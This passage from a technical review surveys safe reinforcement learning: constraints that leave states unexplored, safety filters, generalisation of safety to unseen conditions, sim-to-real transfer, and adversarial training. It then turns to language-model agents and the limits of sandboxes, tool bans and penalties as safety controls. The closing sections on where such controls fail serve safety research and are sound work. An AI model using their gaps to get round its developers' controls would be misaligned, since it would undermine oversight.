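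### Fifteen squares without data

A variant of the five-by-five grid shows the problem. As before, the agent trains from one end of the bottom edge, with the goal at the other end, and the test starts in the far corner. But now a safety rule forbids the agent from entering the upper three rows during training.

| Row | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
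| 4 | Test start | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| 3 | No data | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| 2 | No data | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 0 | Training start | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Goal |

The rule does not lower the return in training, because the best route, with a return of 1.88, runs along the bottom edge and is still allowed. But the rule leaves 15 of the 25 squares without data. The agent can try only 31 of the 96 pairs of non-goal square and move. Of the other 65, 60 start in the forbidden rows and five would enter them.

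At the test start, a tabular agent has the same initial Q-value for every move. If it breaks ties at random, it needs 24 moves on average to get back to the permitted rows, which are three moves away. It therefore loses 0.96 in reward on average, instead of the 0.12 it would lose by the shortest route. If it always takes the first move on its list, and that move is "up", it stays in the corner forever.

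The dynamics allow the agent to reach every square, so the constraint alone creates the support shift, and more training can't remove it. Suppose the up and down controls are swapped in the upper rows of one version of the grid. An agent that obeys the rule receives the same training data in both versions, as in the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, so it can't learn which move leads back. A neural network might apply what it learned in the lower rows, but in the swapped version it would choose the wrong move.

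A cost budget is less restrictive than a ban. If the agent may spend an average of 0.1 steps per episode in the upper rows, it can take 1,000 steps there over 10,000 episodes, or about 17 for each of the 60 pairs. It can then learn the way back, though slowly.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) measured a similar loss of coverage in an agent that balances a pole on a cart. A safety policy took over when the cart was in danger of leaving its track. The agent reached its goals less often when the starting position or the goal was near an end of the track. This is only partial evidence that the agent had learned too little about those areas, because the safety policy was also active during the measurement and blocked many of the agent's actions there.

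### When the forbidden states hold nothing worth learning

Suppose instead that entering the upper rows destroys the robot. No action would help there, so the agent loses nothing by never practising in those rows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this argument. Its safety filter allows every action that leaves the agent able to avoid failure for ever, and replaces any other action with an allowed one. An agent that learns an optimal policy behind this filter, and keeps the filter on after deployment, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

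The theorem assumes that the dynamics never change and that every episode starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the agent can stay safe. It therefore doesn't cover a test that starts in an unrecoverable state, or a wind that blows the agent into one. The theorem also requires the filter to use the exact set of recoverable states. A certified safe set is usually smaller than the true one, so a filter based on it can keep the agent out of states where it could have practised recovering.

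In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the filtered agents never broke a constraint during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents with a filter earned high rewards early in training near lava, with few violations. An agent without one reached a reasonable reward but broke the constraint throughout training. These experiments show that filtering can speed up learning, but they don't measure robustness to changed dynamics.

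*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) warns that an agent trained with a safety filter may also come to depend on it and perform badly without it. The paper's own agents avoid this problem because they keep the filter after training. In its experiments, a real drone that was given a filter only after training followed its path poorly once the filter began to intervene, while a drone trained with the filter flew more smoothly.

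*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) switched the filter off after 1,000 training episodes. The agents still did better than agents that had never had one, because the filter had helped them find a rare reward. When the filter was phased out instead, the agents still broke the safety rule sometimes, but much less than unprotected agents. This is close to a direct test of whether protected training leaves an agent worse off, and it found no such harm, though the environment stayed the same after the filter was removed.

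### How safety holds up in unseen environments

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether constrained policies stay safe for new patients in a diabetes simulator. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For each type of diabetes and age group, they trained eight constrained algorithms on one simulated patient and tested them on nine others, with no further learning. The table shows five of the eight algorithms. The risk index gives more weight to dangerously low glucose, and a lower score is better.

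| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The targets were a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 10.4 percentage points on average, or about two and a half hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training.

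So a policy that satisfies its constraint in training may violate it elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that the constraint caused the failure, because there was no unconstrained agent for comparison and any agent trained on a single patient is likely to overfit. These algorithms can also exceed their budgets while they learn, so they could visit bad states more freely than a strictly safe explorer could.

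Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a filter that forecasts each patient's glucose. It discourages actions that would take the forecast below 80, which is 10 above the clinical limit. In type 2 patients with an insulin pump, time in range rose by 13.5 points for CPO and 14.2 for PPO-Lagrangian. The filter did little to improve policies that were already poor.

The paper also proves that an action the filter permits is safe with high probability if the forecast is rarely too high by more than the margin. The filter tested is weaker than the one in the proof because it makes flagged actions less likely instead of banning them, and it ignores the forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80. Safety depends on the forecasts, which an unannounced meal or acute stress could make wrong.

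*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained algorithms on simulated robots with a cost limit of zero. Values for gravity, friction, mass and two other quantities ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The test used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. CPO and Saute, an algorithm that tells the agent how much more cost it may incur, kept their costs low in the new conditions but earned little reward. The other algorithms' results varied widely. An agent can therefore remain cautious under new dynamics and lose reward rather than safety, although each result rests on only three training runs.

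Changing the number of agents can also cause failures. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports that methods trained with three agents became unsafe as more agents joined. The paper's own method, which builds the constraint into the controller, remained safe.

An agent that is allowed to fail during training can still fail in the same way in new environments. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained DQN agents on five-by-five grids that each contained one square of lava. The agents could step into the lava during training and learn from it. After training on 1,000 grids, they still stepped into lava in grids they had not seen.

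### Failing in a simulator first

One way to get the missing data is to let the agent fail in a simulator and apply the constraint strictly only in the real world. Differences between the two are usually handled by domain randomisation, which trains the agent on many versions of the simulator with different physical parameters. But this normally constrains only the average cost across versions, so a policy can satisfy the constraint even if it far exceeds the limit in the version most like the real robot.

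As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the real cost is at most

$$C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D$$

where C_sim is the average simulated cost and L_C limits how quickly future cost changes from one state to another. D̄ is the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. With γ = 0.99 and L_C = 1, a distance of only 0.01 per step allows the real cost to exceed the simulated one by 0.99.

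Nobody can measure D̄ without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each step, it adds a penalty to the cost, equal to λ times the variance of the simulators' next-state predictions. If four simulators all predict that a slow turn will end at 1.0 metres, the penalty is zero. If they predict 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres for a fast turn, the variance is 0.05, and λ = 10 gives a penalty of 0.5. The agent therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends on details the designers are unsure of.

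In tests by As and colleagues, SPiDR met the safety constraint on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, without any training on the real machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it badly in reality. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the target. A third method, RAMU, followed its commands in only about 12% of trials on the four-legged robot and fell over in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial.

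The safety proof requires the extra cost to be at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. Disagreement between simulators can't reveal an error they all share. If every version leaves out tyre slip, their predictions may match perfectly for a turn in which the real car would skid. There is some evidence that SPiDR can tolerate such errors. In a simulated race-car test that included effects missing from the training simulator, it was the only method to stay within budget.

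This approach depends on the simulator modelling the forbidden states correctly. Engineers usually have the least real data about those states, so that part of the simulator is the hardest to check.

An agent can also continue to learn after the transfer. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) let an agent learn about catastrophes in several simulated environments, then explore a new environment while planning to avoid them. The agent earned more reward and had fewer failures than other adaptive agents. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, started from a policy trained under different dynamics and also stayed within its safety budget when it learned from camera images. Its guarantee assumes that the starting policy is safe under all the dynamics the agent initially considers possible, so the policy could be unsafe if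 the real dynamics are not among them.

### Learning from recorded failures

Recordings of earlier failures, perhaps from an older machine or one under a human operator, can supply the missing data without further harm. Lu and colleagues point out that support shift is not an obstacle for a learner whose recordings cover the test environments well.

In their lava grids, Kenton and colleagues trained a classifier on the agents' stored experience to predict which actions lead to lava, then used it to block those actions in unseen grids. This reduced the number of catastrophes, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer unseen grids than the agent without it, possibly because the classifier was too cautious. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) raises the same concern, that an inaccurate filter can rule out the best safe action.

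The classifier detects danger only one step ahead. In the game CoinRun, an agent can make a jump that unavoidably lands it in lava several steps later. Kenton and colleagues found that combining several agents, which had helped in the grids, did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. A learned model of the dynamics can predict further ahead. *CAPSULE* (2026) first trains such a model on recorded data. In simulated running and hopping tasks, its agent then broke safety limits much less often than those trained with the methods it was compared against.

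Recordings of failures don't necessarily show how to recover. If every recording in the restricted grid ended as soon as the agent entered the third row, the data would identify the five moves that cross the line but not the way back from the far corner. To show the way back, the recordings would have to continue after the failure and include attempts to recover, some of them successful.

### Training against an adversary

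A robust constrained problem requires the agent to stay safe under the worst conditions as well as the usual ones. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, represent those conditions as an opponent that takes an action of its own on every step. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers respond to what the car does. The problem is

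$$\max_\pi\min_{\bar\pi}J_r(\pi,\bar\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\bar\pi}J_u(\pi,\bar\pi)\ge b$$

where π is the agent's policy, π̄ the adversary's, J_r the return and J_u a safety score that must not fall below b.

The usual price on cost can fail here, because the adversary that does most damage to the reward may not be the one that does most damage to safety. Suppose b = 5 and the adversary can respond to the agent's policy in two ways:

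| Adversary's response | Reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Block the lane | 2 | 10 |
| Swerve | 8 | 4 |

The policy is unsafe, because swerving brings the score down to 4. But an adversary that minimises the reward plus 0.5 times the score prefers to block, since 7 is less than 10. The agent then sees a score of 10 and appears safe. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract a penalty only when the score is too low:

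$$J_r-\lambda\max\{0,\;b-J_u\}$$

With λ = 30, blocking gives 2 and swerving gives 8 − 30 = −22, so the adversary swerves and exposes the violation. If λ were below 6, the adversary would still block.

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far, with a range of uncertainty around each prediction.
2. Choose the agent's policy by assuming the most favourable dynamics within that range, but the worst adversary.
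3. Choose the adversary's policy by assuming the least favourable dynamics within the range.
4. Play the two policies against each other in the real training environment and add the results to the data.

RHC-UCRL could overcome the lack of coverage by exposing the agent to an adversary during training. In the restricted grid, an adversary able to push the agent upwards would force it into the forbidden rows, where it would have to learn the way back. But the agent would then break the rule while it learns. RHC-UCRL bounds the total violation over training but doesn't prevent individual violations. Using it on a real machine would also require engineers to disturb the machine deliberately before it had learned to cope.

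The bounds on regret and violation both contain

$$\beta_T^H\,C^H H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$$

where T is the number of episodes, H their length, β the width of the uncertainty range and Γ a measure of how hard the dynamics are to learn. C depends on how sharply the dynamics, the policies and the model's uncertainty can change from one state to another. If all those limits are 1, C is 4√3, or about 6.9. For episodes of ten steps, C^H is then about 255 million. The average loss still shrinks towards zero under the paper's conditions, but the bound is of no practical use at this size.

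The violation bound also seems too low, because a finite penalty can leave a small violation in every episode. Suppose the agent makes a single decision, picking a number a between 0 and 1, and earns a reward of a. Above 0.5, its safety score falls short by (a − 0.5)². If the penalty is λ times the shortfall, the best choice is 0.5 + 1/(2λ), which leaves a shortfall of 1/(4λ²) even when the agent has full knowledge of the problem. The theorem sets λ to T^κ, with κ between 0 and 0.5. At κ = 0.1, the shortfalls add up to T^0.8/4, which grows faster than √T but more slowly than T.

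The experiments used neural networks and a hand-picked λ on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and holding a pendulum upright. An adversary disturbed the motion on every step. On the cart, RHC-UCRL kept the cost below its limit of 30, while a robust agent without the constraint exceeded that limit from about episode 1,000. RHC-UCRL also earned slightly more reward on that task. On the pendulum it earned less, but only RHC-UCRL stayed safe. The comparison shows that robustness to disturbances doesn't bring safety unless the objective includes safety. It doesn't show how either agent would cope with a disturbance that the training adversary could not produce.

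## Do the same trade-offs appear in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text that calls tools or runs code, and then reads the results. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. Unlike the agents in the grids, these start with a lot of knowledge, because the base model learned from a huge collection of text. This knowledge makes good actions much easier to find, but it also narrows what the agent tries.

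### How a language model learns by trial and error

The language model is the policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Some tokens form commands, such as a search or a line of code, and the environment adds their output to the text. At the end, a program checks the result, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

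In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model attempts the same task n times. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average reward of the n attempts and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely.

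Exploration comes from randomness in how the model picks tokens. Two attempts may differ only in wording, or they may follow different plans and call different tools. A temperature setting controls this randomness, much as α does in a Boltzmann policy. Like an entropy bonus, it doesn't direct the model towards what is still unknown. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is highest at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and that self-checking and rare solutions tend to appear when entropy is high.

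### Entropy collapse

This randomness can disappear early in training. In entropy collapse, the model becomes almost deterministic, so repeated attempts at a task are nearly identical and teach it little. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied eleven models from four families, without any measure to keep entropy up. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. The results fitted the curve

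$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where R is the score on test problems, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. When the entropy reaches zero, the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. A starting entropy of 0.3 would reproduce the figures above: a fall of 73% takes it to 0.081, and the curve then gives 76% of the total gain.

Entropy falls when the answers a model already prefers are also the ones that earn rewards. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, for an entropy of 0.61. If A is correct and training raises its share to 90%, entropy drops to 0.33. If B is correct and training brings both to 50%, entropy rises to 0.69. Cui and colleagues found that the first case dominates through most of training.

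Entropy also falls when a model learns successfully, because a model that has found the right answer should stop trying others. The curve therefore doesn't prove that low entropy limits a model's performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings and questions whether entropy affects performance directly.

Cui and colleagues restrain updates to the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy, whereas maximum-entropy RL would add a bonus for randomness everywhere. According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the training library verl, this beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that Clip-Cov, one version of this method, slows entropy collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In one run without Clip-Cov,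 entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated, while some other runs made useful progress with low entropy.

### New solutions or better use of old ones?

If a model mostly reinforces what it already does, training may never take it beyond the base model. Researchers test this by comparing success in one attempt with success in many. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimated chance that at least one of k answers is correct is

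$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all problems. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53.

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while a trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Training raises pass@1 from 10% to 54%, but with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves practically all ten problems and the trained model only six.

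Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others, with these results in per cent:

| Updates | pass@1, training | pass@1, test | pass@256, training | pass@256, test |
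|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

After update 150, pass@1 improved mainly on the training problems, while pass@256 kept falling on both sets. In a separate comparison on 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

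Entropy collapse explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They suggest that the base model's knowledge limits exploration, because answers far from its usual output are mostly nonsense and receive no reward, so training pushes the model back towards familiar ones.

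The evidence has exceptions. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared produced test pass@256 scores slightly above the base model's (69.2 to 69.7, against 69.1). In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, but it failed on four that the base model solved.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky answers. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a pass@256 of 92%. They therefore counted a correct answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

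But guessing can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They also read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve. For 24 of the 25 problems in one school-level set, at least one line of reasoning was correct.

Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. They assume large groups of attempts and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. If correct reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time, and a fifth of attempts reason correctly, then the average advantage is 0.97 for correct reasoning and −0.24 for faulty reasoning, so correct reasoning becomes more common. But if the model never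 produces correct reasoning for a problem, GRPO has none to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with the view that training only sharpens what the model can already do.

### More attempts at hard tasks

A model can also fail to learn from a hard task because it makes too few attempts. If all n attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give the probability that a group contains both outcomes as

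$$P_{\text{sig}}=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For p = 0.05, this is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32.

They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write Python code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. There were only 90 training tasks, and the agent attempted each 32 times per update for 90 updates, or 259,200 episodes in all. A small penalty discouraged it from moving far from the base model. With the same limits on turns and text, the average score on new tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. On a harder set that included apps absent from training, it rose from 19.7% to 66.1%.

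Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, training once for each change. With the turn limit used in training, the full method scored 79.5% on the easier test set.

| Change | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the base model | −7.0 |
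| Hardest tasks left out | −6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | −1.8 |

The second row is the most direct evidence that more exploration helps, but the agent with eight attempts also had only a quarter of the data. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed after about 70 updates and performance on a validation set stopped improving. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite effect in mathematics, where a penalty ten times as strong left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128. Whether staying close to the base model preserves variety or limits the model can therefore depend on the setting.

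Pu and colleagues argue that their agent went beyond its base model, because it solved 86.9% of tasks in a single run while the base model solved 58.9% in the best of four. Four attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to overtake trained ones. Pu and colleagues' result does show that reinforcement learning can produce a large practical gain that a few extra attempts by the base model would not.

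### Do the gains carry over to unseen environments?

Even a large gain may depend on the tools and format the agent trained with. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in four others, with no further learning. The agent made eight attempts per task in training. The table shows the results for the larger model:

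| Training environment | Score there, before and after | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.59 → 86.50 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.19 → 46.12 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 33.63 → 80.88 | +6.65 |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 26.56 → 92.00 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.00 → 88.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the larger model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in and 3.44 in the others. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.32. Learning carried over much better within an environment. After the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

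Training in one environment helped in another when the two required similar skills. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training on BabyAI cut the score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list. The list resembles the false clue on the cross-shaped grid, which worked in training but was missing in the test.

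Trained agents also explored poorly when something went wrong. One agent trained on AlfWorld kept repeating nearly the same search when it had to answer questions, much as Ghosh and colleagues' DQN agent repeated wrong guesses about clothing. Across all the environments, more than 10% of failures involved agents that stuck to an early belief without checking it.

A less realistic training environment can prepare agents better for new tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, helped agents more in a simulated science laboratory than training on the more realistic AlfWorld did. Giving agents richer information about the state, and having them reason step by step during training, also helped them in new domains.

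None of these experiments isolates the effect of exploration on performance in unseen environments. Xi and colleagues kept the number of attempts fixed, and Pu and colleagues tested the change from 32 to eight attempts only on tasks in familiar apps. None of the experiments closely matches the grid experiments in which Jiang and colleagues compared exploration methods directly.

### What the agent may not try

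Developers restrict language-model agents mainly by limiting what their actions can affect. A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can run code and make mistakes without affecting other systems, as in a simulator. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld agent used a sandboxed Python interpreter, and their software-repair agent worked in a separate container.

Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, as described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026.

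A restriction on tools works like the ban on the upper rows of the grid. Without an email tool in training, an agent can't send a harmful message, but it also gets no practice in correcting one. If it receives the tool after deployment, it has to rely on what it learned from text and other tools.

Limits on length seem to do less damage. Pu and colleagues allowed 50 turns per episode in training and 100 in testing. The extra turns, together with room for more text, raised the trained agent's score from 79.5% to 83.2% on the easier set and from 54.6% to 66.1% on the harder one. The agent could therefore use extra room it hadn't had in training, though the study didn't include an agent trained with 100 turns for comparison.

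Developers can also penalise unwanted behaviour. In the software-repair task, Pu and colleagues gave a reward of −0.2 when an attempt produced no usable patch, compared with 0 for a wrong patch. Such a penalty discourages an outcome but doesn't limit how often it happens. A Lagrangian method could adjust the penalty to keep the outcome within a set limit, but it would need to observe the outcome often enough. If a harmful action occurs in one attempt in 1,000, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts contain an example, so most updates carry no information about it.

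### Where the comparison with constrained MDPs holds

A cap on turns fits the constrained MDP exactly. Each turn has a cost of 1, the budget is the cap, and the software enforces it in every episode, not just on average. A tool ban also fits, as a limit on the available actions. The penalty for moving away from the base model looks similar, but it limits how much the model changes rather than how much harm it does, so it offers no protection if the base model already does something dangerous.

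The theorems on safe exploration don't carry over to harmful behaviour within those limits. Many of their bounds grow with the number of states, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. Bounds for larger problems need known features that describe the dynamics, rewards and costs, and nobody has such a description for an agent working with real software. The methods that keep an agent safe from its first episode onwards also need a safe baseline policy. A base model is a starting policy, but good behaviour in tests doesn't establish its expected cost or safety margin.

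A limit on average cost would also protect poorly against rare, serious harm. If each of Pu and colleagues' 259,200 training episodes had a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one such action during training would be about 93%. A sandbox protects against this to the extent that it stops harmful actions from having outside effects.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The aim is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.
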